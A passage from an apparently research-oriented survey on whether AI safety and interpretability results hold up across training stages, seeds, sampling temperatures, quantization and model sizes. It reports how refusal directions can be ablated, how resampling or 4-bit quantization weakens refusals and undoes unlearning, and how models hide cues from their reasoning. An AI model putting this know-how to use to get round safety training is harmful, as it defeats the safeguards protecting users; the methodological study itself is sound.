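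The average persistence of safety was 0.84 at both DPO settings Plaut tried, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first and safety second, hardly any of the helpfulness gain survived, with an average persistence of 0.11 at one setting and 0.04 at the other.

DPO's penalty for moving away from the model at the start of a stage can't explain the asymmetry, because it applied equally to both stages. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Ineffective helpfulness training could also explain both halves of the asymmetry, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out. If helpfulness training had no effect at all, training in either order would give the same model as safety training alone, so the persistence of safety would be 1 and the persistence of helpfulness would be 0.

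The original models had less room to improve in helpfulness than in safety. One evaluator gave them 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1.4 to 1.7 for safety. Helpfulness training still changed the models somewhat. A fairer comparison would adjust the two stages until each, used alone, changed the original model by a similar amount. It is also unclear whether the result extends to refusals in ordinary chat. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken those refusals.

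### Checkpoints that respond differently to the same training

How much of a behaviour survives can also depend on how the model was trained before developers introduced the behaviour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, which added about 1% to its training data. One branch was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them.

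All branches then had the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. At that point, the web and safety branches differed by only about a percentage point in refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety branch was never ahead. The researchers then trained them further, either with DPO on general preference data or with reinforcement learning that rewarded finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The table shows the average drop in refusals over three sets of harmful requests:

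| Text at the end of pretraining | Further training | Drop in refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Web | DPO | 32.2 |
| Safety | DPO | 24.0 |
| Safety, then web | DPO | 35.9 |
| Web, then safety | DPO | 20.9 |
| Web | Reinforcement learning | 16.9 |
| Safety | Reinforcement learning | 6.1 |

The two branches that read both kinds of text saw the same material in opposite orders, and the safety text helped only when it came last. The reinforcement learning was on arithmetic and had nothing to do with safety, and both branches reached about 59% correct. An evaluation just before the reinforcement learning would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

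The three seeds per branch varied fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but not the last stretch of pretraining, so part of the gap could be specific to these branches. Lu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with Pythia-1B, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The same amount of text produced a smaller gap after longer pretraining, falling from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Such a short stretch of text may therefore make little difference to a fully pretrained model. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

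### Refusal directions after further training

Further training can make an ablation result out of date even if the behaviour stays the same. In many models, removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to make refusal less vulnerable to this. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with those from all earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them.

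Coalson and Hong then tested all ten directions in the resulting version of Llama-3-8B. The directions from the first five rounds were still active on harmful requests. Their cosine with the model's activity was 0.07 to 0.08 on those requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The directions from the last five rounds were hardly active. To see which directions could still cause refusals, they added them one at a time while the model responded to harmless requests. Five of the ten reduced the share of requests it answered to below 80%, and three of those to below 10%.

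Removing the directions had almost no effect. Even without all ten, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests, so something other than these directions could produce refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have created nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions would miss. The first direction had been necessary for refusal before this training, but not afterwards. The training deliberately built alternatives to each direction, so ordinary updates may change the role of refusal directions less.

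### What to retest after an update

A team that relies on an ablation or a steering vector should first apply it unchanged to the old and new checkpoints, using the same prompts. This requires no training, and using the same prompts makes small changes easier to detect. If the effect has shrunk, the team should repeat the search before concluding that the mechanism is gone, because other heads may have taken over. If an ablation is meant to block a dangerous behaviour, the team should also test for that behaviour with the ablation in place, because further training may have created another way to produce it.

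Behaviours unrelated to the update need retesting too. Training on arithmetic reduced refusals in both branches Lu and colleagues tested, and emergent misalignment can appear after a model has learned most of its fine-tuning task. The team should compare results question by question, because an unchanged average can hide new failures. Questions the model failed at an earlier stage are a good place to start. For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai could use the preceding training stage to identify the questions on which the final model yielded most, with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 when they used a sibling model. The team should also include new questions, because the model may now fail on questions it handled before or was never asked.

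The team should run these tests after every stage of training, because two models that do equally well before a stage can differ after it. Even if a trial update succeeds, the team should test the exact checkpoint it intends to release, because Feng and colleagues found that continuations from one saved state could end with very different rates of admitting failure.

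## Does an effect survive the conditions of deployment?

Even the same checkpoint can behave differently in deployment than it did in testing. Researchers often measure an intervention's effect with one prompt format, one temperature and 16-bit arithmetic. Users write prompts in their own way, and the company serving the model may add a system prompt, choose another temperature or store the weights at lower precision.

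### Asking the same question five times

A language model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i. The program that runs the model then picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a reply to a harmful request would begin with a refusal 60% of the time and with "Sure" 40% of the time. At T = 0.5, those figures would be 69% and 31%. At T = 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

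Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each. (A sampling seed fixes the random choice of tokens, and has nothing to do with training.) Another model labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A decision "flipped" if the five answers at one temperature didn't all get the same label. The table shows the percentage of requests with a flip:

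| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

Qwen 3 was the least stable model at temperature 0, but Llama was at temperature 1, so a stability ranking at one temperature doesn't carry over to another.

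The flip rate also depends on the number of answers. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, a set of five answers will include a flip 41% of the time, and a set of 20 will include one 88% of the time. The rate also depends on how the answers are labeled. Over all 20 answers to a request, 24.9% of decisions flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

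Flips don't necessarily change the average refusal rate, and an experimenter can reduce their influence on a measured treatment effect by sampling more answers. They matter more for a promise that the model will refuse a particular request, because a user can ask again. When a model had complied with a request at least once in 20 answers, Larsen estimated that a user would typically need about two attempts to get it to comply.

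The effect of temperature on the average can also differ between models. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, a higher temperature made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

The same model can give different answers to the same request even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of Larsen's requests, and Llama for 73.4%. Some of the changes in label came from the judge, which labelled identical answers differently for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests.

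The texts themselves probably differed because of rounding, which also makes training runs diverge. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. Changes in batch size are the largest source of variation when someone submits the same prompt repeatedly, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A new driver or software version can also change the arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

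A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After the first differing word, the rest of the text can diverge.

They tested four models on every combination of two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, it was 1.71 points. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so small numerical differences have more chances to change the result. These results used bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that stores only seven binary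 digits after the leading one. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared for both models on this test.

Fixed-order arithmetic can also remove the variation, but a repeatable answer may still have scored only slightly higher than an alternative. Researchers who measure an intervention's effect under greedy decoding should therefore test many prompts, and run the model with and without the intervention on the same hardware and at the same batch size.

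### The same code on another graphics card

Interpretability experiments can have this problem even when the network's weights are fixed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 and three larger models. The pathways did nothing on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, but some interventions on the residual stream activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Liu and Chen then tested whether detectors could tell these successes from genuine ones. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hidden-pathway success above a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

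When one GPT-2 configuration was rerun with the same code on a different GPU, one detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, so a detector that had looked moderately useful now looked useless. This was the largest change reported for that configuration, so it isn't typical. On an easier task, which covered all interventions rather than only the successful ones, no detector's score changed by more than 0.05.

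Liu and Chen attribute the differences to steps that run before the scoring, including an optimiser that searches for directions to intervene on. Different rounding can lead that search to different directions, so the interventions tested on the two GPUs were partly different. Loading the first run's directions on the second GPU would show how much of the change came from the search.

### Steering with new prompts

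A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still push many answers the wrong way. Tan and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* for 40 datasets. On several of them, steering had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs. For example, if steering raises a score by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is still +1.

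They also extracted vectors under one system or user prompt and applied them under another. The vectors generally worked less well under the new prompt, but the drop was smaller when the model behaved similarly under both prompts. How steerable a behaviour was depended mostly on the dataset and was largely similar across the two models they tested.

A steering vector is an average of activation differences, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors work better when those differences point in similar directions. Low agreement among the differences is therefore a partial warning sign that a vector may be unreliable.

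**Steering for faithful reasoning.** *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their reasoning. The researchers extracted steering vectors meant to make models mention the cue, and measured the change in how often the models did so.

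In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised this rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (difficult science questions). The effect depended mainly on the test questions, and a vector extracted from another dataset worked about as well as one from the same dataset. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from MMLU and BBH had almost no effect on their own datasets but worked on GPQA. A vector that fails in the setting where it was made may therefore still work elsewhere.

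Steering didn't seem to work by making Gemma-3 12B rely more on the cue. On MMLU, the share of answers that followed the cue hardly changed (32% before steering and 35% after), while the share of those answers in which the model hid the cue fell from 31% to 5%. But the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, showed almost no effect on any dataset. Nguyen and colleagues varied the cue only on GPQA and the dataset only with the professor cue, so their results don't show whether the large effect on MMLU would persist with a different cue.

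**Prompt templates.** In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether function vectors, which stand in for the examples in a prompt, still work when the prompt's template changes. The tests covered six models and 12 tasks, with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.738 when the vector came from the same template and 0.744 when it came from another. The largest loss was in English-to-Spanish translation, where accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.656. Vectors transferred as well between templates of different styles as between templates of similar styles.

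The model mattered far more for some tasks. When the task was to name a word's category, steering reached an accuracy of 0.902 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.085 in Llama. Nadaf reports results at the best layer and strength, so a team that fixes both in advance may see larger losses between templates. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors was almost useless for predicting transfer, so there is little alternative to testing the new template directly.

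### Quantization and unlearning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Unlike a change of prompt, it alters the weights slightly. According to *Jagged Robustness* (2026), the most common approach is to quantize the model after training. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. In a simple version, the program sets a step size from the largest weight in a group, then rounds every weight in the group to the nearest step.

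This rounding can undo unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. Yuan and Yuan credit Zhang and colleagues (2025) with discovering that 4-bit quantization could restore forgotten text and that 8-bit quantization did not. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to the size of the rounding steps. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values remain different.

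But small changes can survive coarse rounding when there are many of them. If many weights each change by 0.02 and the rounding step is 0.1, about a fifth of them will cross a rounding boundary. Those weights each change by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change across all the weights is still 0.02. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) therefore looked for another cause and found one in the unlearning software.

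Several widely used programs store the weights in bfloat16 during unlearning and round them to the nearest bfloat16 value after every update. Near 0.6, those values are about 0.004 apart, so an update of 0.00001 disappears. Near 0.001, they are much closer together, so the same update has an effect. In the settings that Yuan and Yuan highlight, rounding froze 83% to 95% of the weights. Unlearning had to rely on changes to weights close to zero, and some 4-bit formats round many of those weights to the same value whether or not unlearning changed them.

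To test this, they changed only the rounding. Stochastic rounding rounds a small update up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve it on average. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget news articles, using three seeds for each method, and then quantized it to 4 bits. After quantization, a score for word-for-word recall was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding had also made the model forget more before quantization, so they compared earlier checkpoints. In those checkpoints, quantization raised recall by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding.

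One of the examined programs freezes weights when it runs on a single GPU but not in its usual multi-GPU mode, so two laboratories could follow the same published recipe and reach different conclusions about whether unlearning survives quantization.

### Refusals after quantization

Evidence is mixed on whether safety training survives quantization. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded more often as precision fell from 8 bits to 2, with the steepest rise between 4 and 3. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes the results for quantization after training as inconclusive. Tests of ability are not enough to show whether a given model stays safe. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical exam at 4 bits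 lost the most safety on a test of harmful medical requests.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the "forced start", the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already in place. In the "free start", the model received a jailbreak prompt, which is written to get around safety training, and began the reply itself. The table shows how quantization changed the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

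| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. The quantized Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its drop doesn't mean that quantization made it better at recognising harm.

Kaya also made 8-bit copies as a check on noise. In the forced start, 3% to 10% of replies changed label in these copies, but the overall rates hardly changed. Differences in a 4-bit copy's behavior on individual requests are therefore weak evidence of an effect unless the overall rate has changed too.

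Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with random noise. These changes moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the errors changed behaviour almost in proportion. The shifts therefore depended on the particular pattern of errors. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no shift in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama, so describing a tested model only as "4-bit" is not specific enough.

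### Steering a quantized model

Steering seems to survive quantization fairly well. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted vectors for sentiment and reasoning length separately at each precision, in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit vectors.

They then compared how much mathematical accuracy the models lost when steering had the same effect on sentiment. For 8-bit models, the loss differed from that at 16 bits by −0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.026 to 0.007. That whole interval lies within the margin of 0.03 they had set in advance. The 4-bit interval, −0.067 to 0.033, was too wide for a conclusion. In one case quantization itself did more damage, lowering the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 0.545 to 0.365 at 4 bits before any steering.

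They extracted new vectors each time, so they didn't test whether an old vector still works. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested this for a more elaborate kind of steering that reduces toxic language. It fitted the steering at full precision, applied it to quantized versions of Gemma and Granite models, and found that it still worked at both 8 and 4 bits.

### Testing models and settings together

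Testing one model in many settings, or many models in one setting, can't show whether a change of setting has the same consequence in every model. A factorial test can, because it covers every combination of model and setting, with and without the intervention. The version without it is necessary in each combination because, as with Mistral, the setting may change the starting point. If δₘₛ is the effect in model m and setting s, one can write

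δₘₛ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ,

where μ is the average effect, αₘ is the model's departure from it, βₛ is the setting's, and γₘₛ is whatever remains. The last term is the interaction. If α, β and γ are all small, the effect is stable. If β is large and γ is small, the setting changes the effect by about the same amount in every model, so a team can measure that change in a few models and allow for it in the others. If γ is large, the team has to test each model in each setting.

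In Kaya's table, for example, where the intervention is quantization, the evidence for an interaction between model and starting condition comes from Qwen3-4B. Going from the free to the forced start changes the effect by −5.4 points in that model, compared with +8.5 in Qwen2.5-3B and +10.3 in Llama. The latter two changes differ by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 4 (estimated from the published intervals). A reader who looked only at which results were significant would miss this and could conclude that the interaction is between Qwen2.5-3B, which seems to respond only in the forced start, and Llama, which seems to respond only in the free start.

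The two settings also used different requests, so the comparison alone can't separate the effect of the reply's opening from that of the prompt's content. Kaya partly separated them by adding the opening "Sure, here is" to the jailbreak prompts. Llama's shift went from −10.3 to −1.3, which suggests the opening matters in that model.

Measuring an interaction takes many more prompts than measuring an average effect. Suppose an intervention is tested on two models in two settings, and the effect in each combination has a standard error of 2 points. The average of the four effects then has a standard error of 1 point, but the difference between the models in how much the effect changes between settings has a standard error of 4. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average would take 16 times as many prompts.

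An interaction between an intervention and the setting can also come from the scale used to measure the effect. An intervention that reduces compliance from 50% to 40% in one setting and from 10% to 7% in another has effects of −10 and −3 percentage points, but it reduces the odds of compliance by about a third in both. Checking the result on both scales is useful, especially when a rate starts near 0% or 100%.

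Temperature, template, system prompt, conversation length and precision, with two values each, give 32 settings per model. A team can halve this by testing only the 16 settings in which an even number of the five factors differ from their defaults. These are enough to estimate the influence of each factor and each pair of factors, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. Conversation length is worth including because the experiments on refusal and steering described here mostly used single prompts.

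To generalise to models outside the test, the team also needs to test enough models to estimate how much the effects vary among them, for instance with a random-effects analysis. Some of those models should differ only in their training seed, so that the team can separate variation between training recipes from variation between runs of the same recipe.

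## What can be concluded about a model that is trained only once?

The most direct way to test whether a training recipe consistently produces an effect is to train several more models with it, but this costs too much for the largest models. Researchers instead study smaller models, compare models that other people have trained, or run several experiments inside one training run. Each of these substitutes relies on an assumption that is hard to check without the extra training runs. However, some claims about a single model don't require extra runs.

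### The cost of a rerun

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours (256 GPUs for about two and a half days), so all ten took about 150,000. A single run with a thousand times as much computation would take about 15 million GPU-hours on the same chips. Even after 210 billion tokens, the ten models did little better than guessing on MMLU, so they can't show how much seeds matter for abilities that only stronger models have.

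The seed affected some scores much more than others. The standard deviation between the finished models was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short passage, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two recipes were each run once, a gap of about 0.3 points on HellaSwag would be hard to attribute to the seed, but on HumanEval the gap would need to be about 5 points.

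Some teams rerun only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs because of the cost, but it also repeats the last tenth of one run on three separate sets of data. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three runs shared the first nine tenths of training, so the comparison does not measure variation that arises in that part.

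### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues take four types of validity from the social sciences and use them to ask how a cheaper experiment can go wrong. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical text to pretraining would make a very large model better at reasoning:

| Type | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate more than noise? | One run with the text beats one run without it, but a second pair of runs reverses the order |
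| Internal | Did the treatment cause the difference? | The models that read more mathematics are also newer and have a different architecture |
| External | Does the effect apply to the recipe of interest? | The text helps a model with 1 billion weights but not one with 100 billion |
| Construct | Did the experiment use the intended treatment and outcome? | The researchers add the text in fine-tuning, although the question was about pretraining |

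Training many large models with the text and many without it would deal with the first three, and also with the fourth, provided the test measures reasoning.

### Smaller models and cheaper treatments

A proxy model follows a scaled-down version of the large model's recipe. If ψ is the large recipe and ψ′ the small one, the simplest use of a proxy assumes that

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′),

so that treatment a changes outcome y by the same amount in both. A scaling law makes a weaker assumption, that the effect changes with size in a predictable way. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several cases in which such laws held only as long as the mixture of training data stayed the same. Small models alone can't show that a trend continues, since that takes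 at least one larger model.

Researchers can also keep the large model and use a treatment that takes less compute. To study how much private text a model reveals after pretraining, many fine-tune it on such text for several passes. In pretraining, a model typically reads a document once and soon forgets much of what it read early on, so these experiments tend to exaggerate the leak. This is a problem of construct validity, because the experiment measures the effect of a different treatment. Using an outcome that takes less compute to measure carries the same risk. For example, methods that predict a full benchmark score from a few of its questions have failed for the best models.

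### How often small models pick the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested proxy models on a common decision, the choice of pretraining data. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each. At the smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped a quarter of the way through. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours on newer chips than Madaan and colleagues used.

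Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of all pairs of recipes (A, B) for which

sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B),

where ŷ is the score that the small experiment predicts and y is the average score of the three largest models. Suppose three recipes score 50, 48 and 45 at the large size, and 31, 33 and 28 at the small size. The small models get the first pair wrong and the other two right, so decision accuracy is 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average.

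Ranking the recipes by the results of models with 150 million weights predicted the ranking for models with 1 billion weights with a decision accuracy of about 80%. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute. Accuracy depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough to predict the ranking on a set of easy science questions, but predictions on a set of yes-or-no questions were little better than chance until the models used to make them were trained with nearly as much compute as the target models.

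A prediction can be wrong because of noise between seeds, even if the same recipe is better at every size. At 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes, so the order of two similar recipes may be uncertain even at that size. Magnusson and colleagues saw many of the recipes' trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

An accuracy of 80% also doesn't measure how good the chosen recipe is. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, so a method that put the worst recipe first and ordered the rest perfectly would get only 24 pairs wrong and score 92%. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the worst loss that various measures of agreement allow, and with many candidates even a high correlation can permit the worst possible choice. These are worst cases, not forecasts, but a developer who will use only one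 recipe should also check how much worse the predicted winner is than the true one.

**Learning rates.** Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in the learning rate could change which of two datasets did better, even at the same model size. They trained a 125-million-weight model on a web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original did better at the lower of two similar learning rates, and the stricter version did better at the higher one.

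A simplified calculation shows how the learning rate can change which of two datasets is better. After one training step with learning rate η, the loss changes by approximately −bη + cη², where b measures how quickly the update from a dataset initially lowers the loss and c measures how much overshooting raises it. Suppose dataset 1 has b = 3 and c = 20, and dataset 2 has b = 2 and c = 5. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.028 with dataset 1 and 0.0195 with dataset 2, so dataset 1 is better. At η = 0.1, it falls by 0.10 with dataset 1 and 0.15 with dataset 2, so dataset 2 is better.

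Developers usually tune the learning rate for the data they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues tried to use small models to predict how data recipes would rank after such tuning. Across 23 recipes, small models trained at a standard learning rate often gave the wrong order. When the rate was at least 30 times lower, their ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with 1 billion weights. The 80% figure from DataDecide measures a slightly different kind of prediction, because its large models used settings fixed in advance for their size.

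### Comparing models that already exist

An observational study collects public models instead of training new ones, records how their developers made them, and looks for choices associated with better outcomes. This can provide evidence at the scale of interest, which small proxy models can't. It relies on exchangeability, the assumption that models made with a given choice don't differ from those made without it in other ways that affect the outcome.

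König and colleagues think that this assumption often fails. Newer models tend to have newer architectures, but their developers have also increasingly tuned the training data towards benchmark tasks. Researchers who compare models by architecture would therefore attribute part of the data's effect to the architecture. A laboratory's methods will also look better than they are if it privately tests many versions and publishes only the best score. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about, but many developers don't disclose their data, and some don't disclose the number of weights.

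Few large models are fully documented, so researchers combine model families to get a usable sample. This gives an average effect across families, which is accurate for a particular model only if the effect is about the same in every family or the analysis accounts for how it varies.

### Many experiments in one run

Researchers can answer some questions by making comparisons within a single training run. To measure memorisation, for instance, they can treat each document as a unit and compare documents the model trained on with documents it didn't. Suppose the model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 on the first group and from 3.1 to 2.9 on the second. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the general improvement of 0.2 from the fall of 0.5, which leaves 0.3 as the effect of training on the documents. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

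Such designs also have to assume no interference, meaning that treating one unit doesn't change the outcome for another. This assumption is doubtful inside one network, because every document updates the same weights.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo-2-1B with ten experiments in a single run, which together changed 1.8% of the training data, and used the original model as the control. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work, and all five broadly agreed with the earlier findings. In one, they added the answers to benchmark questions to the training data. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions whose answers appeared four times and by 19 points on those whose answers appeared 144 times.

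To look for interference, they briefly trained a checkpoint on a large dose of one experiment's data and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. When they did the same with the answers to a benchmark of science questions, accuracy on a harder set rose by 6.2 points, which showed that the test could detect interference. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, although the test wasn't suitable for one of the ten. A brief test could also miss effects that build up over a whole pretraining run.

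Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the method for narrow changes that each affect a different outcome. It is less suitable for a trait like honesty, because a network is trained on thousands of documents but has only one general tendency to be honest.

Using many documents doesn't remove the problem of seeds either, because all the documents belong to one training run. König and colleagues consider these designs statistically sound when there are many units. That is consistent with their definition of a recipe, which includes the seed, but it doesn't support a claim about retraining with a different seed.

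### Carrying an effect to other models

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, studied when researchers can take an effect measured by experiment in one population and apply it to a population they can't experiment on. Statisticians call this transporting the effect. The two populations may differ as long as the researchers know which differences matter.

*Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) gives two conditions that are especially important for models. Researchers must measure every moderator that is distributed differently in the two populations, and every combination of moderator values in the target must also occur in the source. They can then estimate the effect τ(v) for each combination v and weight it by how common v is in the target:

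τ_target = Σ τ(v) · P_target(v).

Suppose a steering method raises an honesty score by an average of 10 points in models without reasoning training and 4 points in models with it. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the average increase is 7 points. If 90% of the models in the target population have had reasoning training, the expected average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 points. For a single model with reasoning training, the best estimate is 4 points. That is an average over similar models, so the effect on this one may be higher or lower because of its seed.

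The factors that change an intervention's effect from one model to another are often unknown. Da Silva and colleagues compared many design choices and found none that explained which models responded poorly to steering.

The second condition, overlap, fails when the source contains nothing like the target. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* gives the example that researchers can't apply results from patients with a body-mass index above 35 to people who are only at risk of obesity. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) adds that any experiment has a "transportable population" to which its result can apply, and that recording more about the participants doesn't enlarge it. None of the repeated pretraining runs described so far used a model with more than 7 billion weights. If an effect depends on size, those runs can't establish what it is in a model with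 several hundred billion weights unless researchers assume how it changes between those sizes.

### An effect that reverses with size

Imagine an intervention that has a benefit and a cost, both of which depend on the model's size. Let x be the number of tenfold increases above 100 million weights, and let the effect on some score be

τ(x) = 6 + 3x − 2x².

| Weights | x | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | +6 |
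| 1 billion | 1 | +7 |
| 10 billion | 2 | +4 |
| 100 billion | 3 | −3 |

A team that tests only the two smallest sizes finds a benefit that grows slightly, from +6 to +7. A straight line through these results predicts +9 at 100 billion weights, where the intervention actually does harm (−3). More seeds at the small sizes would make the +6 and +7 estimates more precise but would not reveal the reversal. A test at 10 billion weights would show the benefit falling to +4, but only if the noise were small enough to distinguish +4 from +7. Even then, the team could predict −3 only by assuming that the curve keeps this shape.

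Madaan and colleagues found that changing the format of MMLU from the standard one raised some models' scores and lowered another's. In the standard format, the model is shown the question with four answers and picks a letter. In the other format, it is shown only the question, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Their 7-billion-weight models scored 25.9% in the standard format and 37.5% in the other, while Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the other.

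A 13-billion-weight model went through the same reversal during its own training, at around 800 billion tokens, so the reversal depends on the amount of training as well as on size. A correction for size alone could therefore have given the wrong prediction. Effects can also be absent below some size. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added synthetic reasoning problems to pretraining, only models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve them, so an experiment on their 179-million-weight model would have made the problems look useless.

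### Does a claim about one model need other seeds?

A company that serves one model to the public only needs to understand that model, so other seeds seem irrelevant. Trott calls research that describes an individual case "idiographic" and research that seeks general claims "nomothetic". He considers most work on the mechanisms of language models nomothetic.

The argument for reruns is that researchers can't tell from one run whether a result is a property of the training recipe or an accident of that run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares rerunning to measuring the same object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length. An example from Sellam and colleagues shows what each side gets right. A BERT checkpoint's gender-bias score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 after an intervention. A new model trained with the intervention from the start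 scores 0.30.

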